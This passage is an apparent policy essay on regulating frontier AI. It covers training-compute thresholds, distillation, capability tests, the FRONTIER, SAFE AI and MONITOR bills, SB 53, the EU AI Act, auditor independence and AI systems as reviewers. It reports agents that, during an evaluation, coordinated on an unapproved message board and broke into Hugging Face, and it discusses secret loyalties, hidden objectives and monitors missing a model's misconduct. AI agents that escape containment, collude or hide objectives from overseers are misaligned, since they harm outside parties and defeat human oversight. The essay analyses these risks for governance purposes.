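A distilled model can fall below all three thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the answers of a large one, the teacher. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment. If Larkfield trains a teacher with 500 billion weights on 100 trillion fragments, it uses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than every threshold in the table. The teacher then writes two trillion fragments of worked answers, and Larkfield trains a student with 20 billion weights on them. Training the student takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/40 of the European threshold and 1/400 of the American ones. If the answers concentrated on biology, the student might keep much of the teacher's worrying ability in that field.

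A recital in the EU Act also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Writing the answers would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the student would still fall well short. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds together a model's original training and any later modifications, and does not mention a teacher.

If the law made every student model inherit its teacher's computing total, a small model that a florist distilled to answer questions about delivery times would be classed among the most powerful in the world. The EU's remedy is more sensible. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This remedy still depends on someone noticing the distilled model.

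Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs. A model that reasons for an hour before answering may outperform a larger one that answers at once. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count this additional computing power.

### Capability

A rule meant to prevent man-made epidemics should ideally depend on what a model can do with viruses, regardless of how its developer built it. Under such a rule, Larkfield's student model would face the same checks as its teacher model. OpenAI also asked Congress for "capability-based" regulation, Stanciuc reports. The EU Act already works this way in principle, because its legal test is capability and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

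A duty to test that depends on a model's abilities is hard to apply, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it has those abilities. Pellworth might ask its new model 20 short questions about viruses, get poor answers and conclude that it has no further duties. Better instructions, extra training or a few software tools might have brought out an ability that the questions missed. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test can substantially change the result, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. If the duty applies only to developers who find such an ability, it gives them a reason to test less thoroughly.

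Capability tests can also raise false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology exam questions but be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work, which is harder. Failing a test suggests that a model is safe only if it was trying to pass.

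Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and worry that regulators who focus on spectacular misuse will overlook smaller, specialised tools. A fairly simple program could wrongly reject thousands of disability claims if a government let it decide them all. No test of advanced abilities would identify it as dangerous, because the danger comes from the job the government gave it.

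The two triggers work better in sequence. A regulator could select models by compute for a short, standard capability test that the developer did not write, and require full verification if the result was bad or unclear. It could also test a random sample of models below the compute threshold, which would give Pellworth a reason not to rely on its 20 questions.

### The size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers if they have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

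| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers in all three tiers would have to publish a report when they deploy a new model. Large developers would also have to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and very large ones would face ongoing outside assessment.

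Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends this as proportionate. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he says the aim is to cover "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and to spare startups. A company's size is easy to measure from its accounts and is a good guide to whether it can afford to comply. It is a much weaker guide to danger, because a man-made virus would be just as harmful if a small business were responsible for it.

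Suppose Pellworth has raised $6 billion from investors, spent it on training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and sold nothing yet. The bill's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so Pellworth would be in the lowest tier, alongside companies that had spent a small fraction as much. It would have to publish a report only when it deployed the model, which the bill defines as making it available to third parties, so it could use the model in-house without publishing anything. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could intervene if catastrophe looked imminent.

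Changing "and" to "or" would bring Pellworth into a higher tier, because its spending alone would be enough. Size might be better used to decide who pays. A public fund could pay for checks on a ten-person company with a dangerous model, so that the company could meet the same standard as Larkfield without going bankrupt.

### The number of users

The number of users matters most for small harms that add up. If an assistant's mistakes injure one user in a million each year, they injure about 200 of Larkfield's users and probably none of a rival's 2,000 customers. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, includes reach among the Commission's criteria for designating a model. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

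However, a model can do serious harm even if it has no customers. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a days-long attack that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

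A duty to verify that began at a million users, or even at one, would not have covered that model. Hugging Face bore the risk without being a customer. The incident doesn't count against triggers based on compute or company size, since OpenAI is among the largest developers, but it suggests that counting a model's running copies and the computers they can reach would measure danger better than counting customers.

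User numbers are also unknown until after release. They are more useful for limiting how quickly a system gains users. Larkfield, for example, could admit a million people first and need new evidence before admitting ten million.

### Autonomy

The more a system can do without a person's approval, the more autonomous it is. An inspector can learn much of this from the system's settings before anyone uses it: which actions need permission, how long the system may run, and which accounts it can open. Larkfield's assistant has one mode in which it suggests each step and another in which it acts unaided. The second mode needs stronger evidence because nobody is there to stop a bad step.

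Askell and Carlsmith apply similar reasoning to a model's character in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine human oversight "during the current period of AI development", and to give this priority over its broader ethical principles. They explain that training is still far from perfect, so a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone intending it. They describe oversight as a safeguard "while other mechanisms are developed". The constitution thus ties giving a model more independence to better ways of verifying its character.

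The argument for this link is good. Supervising a trustworthy model wastes some time, but failing to supervise an untrustworthy one could be disastrous. While nobody can reliably tell them apart, a developer has to give both the same freedom, and too much supervision does less harm than too little. Better verification would let the developer supervise the trustworthy model less without also freeing the untrustworthy one.

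But the constitution states a company's intentions and is not a standard outsiders could enforce. It also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

Autonomy is inadequate as the only trigger because people can misuse a system that has none. For example, a terrorist can carry out instructions from a chatbot that only answers questions. The trigger is also easy to evade. Larkfield could make its assistant ask for approval 300 times a day, which would formally leave it with almost no autonomy, but most users would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. A verifier could expose this by planting obviously harmful requests and counting how many people approved them.

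Since the triggers miss different systems, a law could apply to any system that meets at least one of them. Suppose each of three triggers misses 20% of dangerous systems. If their misses are independent, a law that requires only one trigger to be met will miss 0.8% of those systems, while a law that requires all three will miss about 49%. In practice, the first law will miss more than 0.8% because the misses will overlap. For example, a startup's distilled model could meet neither the compute trigger nor the size trigger. Requiring only one trigger also produces more false alarms. If each trigger wrongly covers 10% of harmless systems, again independently, the law will cover about 27% of them. That seems tolerable if the first consequence is a short test, but not if it is a three-month review.

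### Falling prices and fixed thresholds

AI gets cheaper much faster than legislatures revise laws. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

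This undermines any safety argument that depends on use being expensive. If a certain kind of misuse requires $1 million worth of a model's time today, at this rate it will cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $6,000 in two. An approval based on that expense should expire quickly, as should a rule that ignores a dangerous ability because only governments and large companies can afford to use it.

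However, it would be a mistake to divide the 10²⁶ threshold by 13 every year, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of using AI, not the computing power needed to train it. The price can fall because chips improve or because a competitor forces a company to accept lower profits, even if training a model of a given ability takes as many operations as before. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after an ability first appears, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition arrives.

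Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they do not show how fast dangerous abilities get cheaper. Estimates of the yearly fall in price also vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold, and cites earlier estimates of about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

Trends in training compute create two opposite problems for a fixed threshold. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable. This is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so dangerous models may begin to appear below the threshold unless it is lowered.

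The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to take better algorithms into account but could only raise the thresholds, a restriction that will be hard to defend if small models become dangerous. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. At the current rate, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold in that time. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which may be too often for companies to plan around.

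### A single cut-off or a graded schedule

A single cut-off is easy to understand, and most small developers can easily see that they are below it. But it treats a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations very differently from one trained with 10.1 × 10²⁵, so Larkfield has a reason to stop just short. It is also unclear where the cut-off should be. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Some add further thresholds, including one that would confine models above 10²³ operations to a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

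Instead of a few steps, a graded schedule can make the requirement rise smoothly with the possible harm. Let *H* be the number of people who would die if things went wrong, *p* the probability that releasing the system causes this, and *b* the number of expected deaths that a society will tolerate per release. The expected number of deaths is *p* × *H*, so the release is acceptable only if

*p* × *H* ≤ *b*.

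Dividing both sides by *H* gives the highest acceptable probability:

*p*\* = *b*/*H*.

If *b* is 1 and the worst plausible outcome is 10,000 deaths, *p*\* is one in 10,000. If everyone could die, *p*\* is one in 8 billion. By the rule of three, supporting such a limit at 95% confidence takes about 3/*p*\*, or 3*H*/*b*, trials without a failure. The table assumes, as before, that each trial takes an hour and that 1,000 machines run them in parallel.

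| Deaths if things go wrong | Highest acceptable probability | Failure-free trials needed | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 150 | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 million | One in a million | 3 million | About 4 months |
| 8 billion | One in 8 billion | 24 billion | About 2,700 years |

The table greatly overstates how far developers can rely on testing. Its figures imply that a developer with four months to spare could rely on testing alone for systems that might kill up to about a million people. But the limit *p*\* applies to a whole release, so each trial would have to represent everything the system does until its developer withdraws it.

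Larkfield's assistant performs about 20 billion tasks in 100 days. The chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people would have to be below one in 200 trillion per task to stay below one in 10,000 over that period. Confirming this would take about 600 trillion hour-long tasks without incident, or some 68 million years on the same machines. Testing alone therefore can't show that the risk of 10,000 deaths is low enough, let alone the risk of extinction, unless the testers can show that testing would expose a dangerous system much sooner.

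Other evidence can fill the gap for moderate harms, but hardly for the largest. In the earlier example, the chance that the safety argument was mistaken left a risk of about one in 100,000. That is a tenth of the limit for an event that kills 10,000 people, but 80,000 times the limit for one that kills 8 billion.

The schedule gives developers a good reason to reduce *H*. If Larkfield changed a system that could kill everyone so that it could kill at most 10,000 people, the highest acceptable probability would rise 800,000-fold. But Larkfield would gain just as much by persuading a regulator that *H* had been 10,000 all along, so someone other than Larkfield should estimate it. If several things could go wrong, the expected deaths from all of them together must stay below *b*. Otherwise, a developer could pass by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

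The more fundamental objection is that *b* makes a moral choice look like a technical setting. A limit of one expected death per release could be too lax, since it is about 1,000 times what British nuclear inspectors would normally accept in a year from accidents that kill 100 people at a new plant. It could also be too strict. If a system would save 1,000 lives a month, withholding it because of two expected deaths would be perverse.

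The formula also treats one certain death and a one-in-8-billion chance of extinction as equally bad. Someone who thinks losing everyone at once is especially terrible will want *p*\* to fall faster than *H* rises. An ex post contractualist might object more to the certain death, since there will definitely be a victim to answer to. The formula also doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to *b* or share in the benefits.

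These objections count against letting engineers choose *b*, but they don't show that a standard can do without *b*. A company that states no limit still accepts some risk, and the public can at least argue about a stated limit.

### Before training, in-house and at release

A duty that begins before training has to be about plans, because there is no model to test yet. A developer could declare roughly how much compute it will use, commit to keeping its training records, protect the weights from theft, and write down which results would make it stop. Most of these steps are inexpensive, and some can't be done later, because nobody can inspect records that a company never kept. European developers must already notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the legal test, and they may learn this before training ends.

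Developers need to check a model's behaviour before deploying it internally, since a model inside a company can attack people outside it. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, although it reserves the word "deploy" for supplying a model to others. In Europe, Andrš warns companies not to assume that the AI Act exempts models they keep in-house.

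Verification that starts at internal deployment can still come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a verification standard would itself require evaluations. Inspectors should therefore check containment first: whether the test machines can reach the internet, whether the agents can communicate, and who would notice if they did. They can check much of this without understanding the model, just as an inspector could have checked whether emergency braking was on in Uber's test car.

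Researchers will reasonably object that they train many experimental models and use some of them for only an afternoon. If each one needed a full safety case, a lot of research would stop, including research on safety. A company could instead get its containment approved once and run these experiments inside it. Fuller checks would apply before a model left the contained machines, worked for days without supervision or helped train its successor.

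### Weights that nobody can recall

Larkfield can withdraw a model that it hosts but not weights that it has published. Suppose a hidden flaw leads to ten deaths a month. If Larkfield hosts the model and takes two months to notice the flaw and withdraw the model, 20 people die. If it has published the weights and people go on using them for five years, 600 die. Under the schedule, with *b* set at 1, the highest acceptable chance of such a flaw falls from 5% to about 0.17%, which makes the requirement 30 times stricter for the same model. The difference is smaller for harm that happens all at once, such as the escape of a virus, because withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo it.

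Publishing weights also weakens the safety case. Larkfield can no longer argue that its filters and monitoring will control the model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. Anyone can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Larkfield would mostly have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities and would still lack them after other people had retrained it and connected it to better tools. This gets harder as computing gets cheaper, since people who can't afford to run a large model today may be able to in two years.

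The EU exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless their models pose a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model itself stays the same.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study a model far more thoroughly when they have its weights than when they can only query it, and a small company can build on it without depending on Larkfield's prices. A stricter standard for publication also makes little sense for a model that could do little harm in anybody's hands. For more dangerous models, Larkfield could host the model for a year, see what went wrong, and then decide whether to publish. However, hospitals that may not send patients' records to an outside server would have to do without the model for that year.

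## Who checks, and who may block a release

Under a graded schedule, Larkfield would know how strong its evidence has to be. Someone would still have to examine that evidence, and someone, not necessarily the same person, would need the power to block the release. A driving examiner does both jobs, whereas a surveyor inspects a house and leaves the buyer to decide whether to buy it.

### What a verifier needs

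People who will never see Larkfield's training records can rely on a verifier's report only if it would have been different had Larkfield's claim been false. The verifier therefore needs enough access to find a fault, enough competence to recognise it and enough independence to report it. Her report informs the public, but it makes them safer only if she or someone else has the power to act on it.

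The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire environmental auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which randomly selected factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. The repeat measurements would also be hard to copy for AI, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's honesty as there is for a chimney's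 smoke.

Independent examiners are of little use if they aren't competent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined Bernard Madoff's investment firm several times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. It could demand his records and had no stake in his profits. But the SEC's inspector general later found that it had relied on inexperienced staff, who never took the basic step of confirming with outsiders that his trades had happened.

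A law can fail to secure access because it covers too little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. An outsider can't tell how many of the others broke the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

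In 2018 an engineer warned the owners of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida, of major structural damage to its concrete, but he could not make them repair it. The owners argued about the cost and had not made the main repairs when the building collapsed in 2021, killing 98 people.

A rough calculation shows how much the weakest requirement matters. Suppose Larkfield's assistant has a serious fault. Let *a* be the chance that the verifier's access covers it, *c* the chance that she then recognises it, *i* the chance that she then reports it, and *s* the chance that her report stops the release. The chance that the check protects anyone is

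*a* × *c* × *i* × *s*.

If access, competence and independence each score 95% but the report has only a 20% chance of stopping the release, the product of the four is about 17%. Raising the three high scores to 99% brings the product to 19%. Raising the chance of stopping the release to 95% instead brings it to 81%.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who decides on release |
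|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The company | The company | The company |
| Disclosure with public checking | The company, under headings set by law | Officials | The company |
| Private auditing | The company or the government | Licensed outside bodies | The company, unless the government steps in |
| Government licensing | The government | Officials or licensed bodies | The government |

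Self-certification is quick, and nobody knows a system better than its maker. It would be adequate for the supermarket's recipe chatbot, but it is a poor arrangement for Larkfield, where the managers who decide whether to wait would lose money by waiting.

California's SB 53 combines disclosure with public checking. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law forbids false or misleading statements about such risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must disclose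 how much they involved outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, defends this division of labour. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, and that a first law should produce evidence for later ones because officials may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. This is a sensible case for a first law, and the report accepts that SB 53 should not be the last. However, officials can catch Larkfield breaking a promise but can do little if it promises too little. If its framework allows the release of any assistant with 5,000 clean test tasks, an assistant that meets that standard complies even if the standard is too low.

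One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California emergency office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they do not undermine its reasoning, but they suggest that few people know the subject and that those people move easily between the regulator and the companies.

Under private auditing, the government licenses outside bodies, often called independent verification organisations, and developers must use one. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argued in an endorsement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He said regulators should therefore rely on a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

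A competitive market is a problem because the company under examination is the verifier's customer. Suppose each of five verifiers independently has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If an official assigns one at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If Larkfield can find out how all five would judge the model and hire the most lenient, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Gujarat's remedy of assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would work here too.

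Government licensing is the only arrangement in the table that always makes Larkfield wait while the evidence is inconclusive. Larkfield's users then have to wait for the officials too, and an understaffed office delays safe products as long as dangerous ones. The body that checks a system can also be different from the one that decides on its release. A government can license releases based on private verifiers' findings, or send in its own inspectors and let the company go ahead unless they object. The bills in Congress include both combinations.

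### Law, bills and promises

No federal law yet requires American developers to let anyone else check their models. The table shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who checks | Who can stop a release, besides the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | State officials | Nobody, under this law |
| EU AI Act | Law in the EU | The European Commission | The Commission, if it finds a serious problem |
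| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed bill | Private verifiers | The Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed bill | Private verifiers | The regulator, whose approval every release needs |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | National security agencies | Nobody |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Auditors the companies hire | Nobody |

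*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan published a summary of the revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a release on Targeted News Service. Her office's more detailed summary of the July 2026 version shows how private verification might work. A very large developer would retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development,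 release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

Under the July version's odd benchmark, the verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. No test can measure that. A firm paid by Larkfield would be weighing the benefits of a useful assistant against a chance of killing 50 people, and the people at risk might prefer to leave that decision to an official they can vote out.

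The fines are also smaller than they sound. If each of Larkfield's 200 million users brings in 25 cents a day, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day is 2% of its daily revenue. The fine for defying an emergency order could be ten times as large, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require a given level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

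The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That puts at least some of the burden of proof on the developer. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times larger by then.

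Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is a licensing scheme in which private verifiers do the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.

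Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Both descriptions could be right if companies that depend on the government's goodwill treat a request to wait as an order. Such an informal veto would be worse than a formal one in at least one respect, because a company that disagreed would have no ruling to appeal against.

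The most immediate deadline is also voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds or gets to see.

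The EU's law is stricter than SB 53. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks for independent outside evaluators, but it exempts developers that look for a qualified one and fail to find one.

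### Government, companies or auditors

In September 2026, organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking the government to set binding safety standards, make independent audits mandatory and leave states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The signatories argue that companies have released products that endangered users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose. This is a convincing argument that the government should set the standard, but it leaves open whether the government should also do the checking.

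Companies have moved some way towards the same position. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The endorsement is worth having, but OpenAI may also have liked that the July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that also included an override of state AI laws, alongside a duty of care and a power to block models.

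The industry doesn't agree on audits either. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets and private records.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies publish and follow. This is agreement on disclosure, the minimum step beyond self-certification. The paper also notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models.

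Critics of a stronger role for government fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Private auditors are at least as vulnerable, because the companies pay them. Critics also fear delay, and that concern is harder to dismiss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to pass government tests has real force only if the testing agency, CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards), has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about the July bill, which gave a new official a long list of regulations to write but created the post in one line of the definitions.

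Any estimate of the shortage of checkers involves some guesswork. If five companies each release six models a year, and each model needs ten reviews as long as the 80-day review of DeepMind's safety argument, the work comes to 24,000 days a year, or about 110 full-time specialists. A government could easily afford that many, but it might struggle to hire them because the companies want the same people and pay better. More staff would not solve everything, either. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

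The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. That seems right for the few models that might cause a catastrophe. A private market makes more sense for the thousands of hospitals, banks and employers whose systems could do serious but limited harm, because no single agency could inspect them all.

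### When the government has a stake

A government inspector may be independent of Larkfield without being impartial. Suppose the defence ministry has spent three years building its logistics around Larkfield's assistant. An inspector who fails the next version leaves the ministry with an outdated system and embarrasses whoever signed the contract. Knowing that the ministry will be unhappy can be enough to sway her, even if nobody threatens her.

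The conflict is sharper for abilities that governments want for themselves. The June order offers national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadline. An intelligence agency is well qualified to judge whether a model can break into computer networks, but if the model can, the agency may be as interested in using it as in restricting it. This doesn't show that the officials involved would judge dishonestly, but people who would reject an auditor because Larkfield pays her should notice this conflict of interest too.

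A secret loyalty is the extreme case. A government would gain a great deal if an assistant with 200 million users secretly favoured it, and its inspectors, given deep access, could leave such a loyalty unreported or even ask for it. Separating the office that buys AI from the office that checks it would help with ordinary contracts. For hidden loyalties, a second verifier from outside that government would be better, perhaps from an allied country, which would have its own reasons to look for them. But that verifier would also learn things about the model that the first government would rather keep secret, so states may well refuse.

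Officials could also abuse the power to block a release, for instance to punish a company that had criticised them. The usual protections are a published standard, written reasons and a right to go to court. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a hearing and judicial review.

### Staff who report problems

Employees may notice problems in their daily work that a visiting verifier would need months to find. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

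The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider cannot settle who is right without knowing what the policies allowed and what the researchers passed on. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control how details of a dangerous model are shared, and staff could break such a rule while telling an evaluator something she needed to know. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues with doubts about a model may now hesitate to contact METR, and evaluators will find fewer problems if staff tell them less.

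Clear rules would make such disputes rarer. A developer could agree with its verifier beforehand on which subjects staff may discuss with the verifier and over which secure channel. It could also let an outside body review the dismissal of anyone who had used that channel. Anthropic's agreement with METR did part of this by expressly allowing staff to share confidential information.

The law only partly protects whistleblowers. SB 53, as passed, protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That omission is strange in a scheme built on verification, because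 a developer's own staff are the people most likely to know if it has misled its verifier.

### AI systems as verifiers

If a person could review one of the assistant's tasks in a minute, reviewing all 200 million tasks it does each day would take more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human reviewers can sample the tasks, but a sample will probably miss rare failures. AI systems will therefore do much of the reviewing, and somebody will have to assess how well they do it.

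An AI system may write a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, but a small program that people have examined can check every step, so nobody has to trust the system. No such program exists for checking claims about a model's dispositions. The available evidence on AI supervisors is not encouraging either. The results of Engels and colleagues' supervision games were poor, and Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct inside the company.

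One way to test an AI reviewer is to plant faults and count how many it finds. If it finds all 60 planted faults, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. But that figure covers only faults like the planted ones, and people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The figure is also unreliable if the reviewer can tell it is being tested. A reviewer from the same company as the model may share its blind spots, and if an intruder has corrupted the company's training data, both may have the same secret loyalty. Using a reviewer from another company reduces these risks, but models trained on much the same internet text, or on one another's outputs, may still have similar weaknesses.

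An AI reviewer's alarms are much easier to check than its approvals. If it reports that the training data contains instructions to favour one investor's hotels, a person can read the passage it points to, but a person can check a report that it searched a trillion words and found nothing only by repeating the search. A regulator could reasonably let an alarm hold up a release for a few days while people look at the evidence. It should not accept a clean report in place of human approval until someone has measured what the reviewer misses, and nobody yet knows how to measure that well for hidden objectives.
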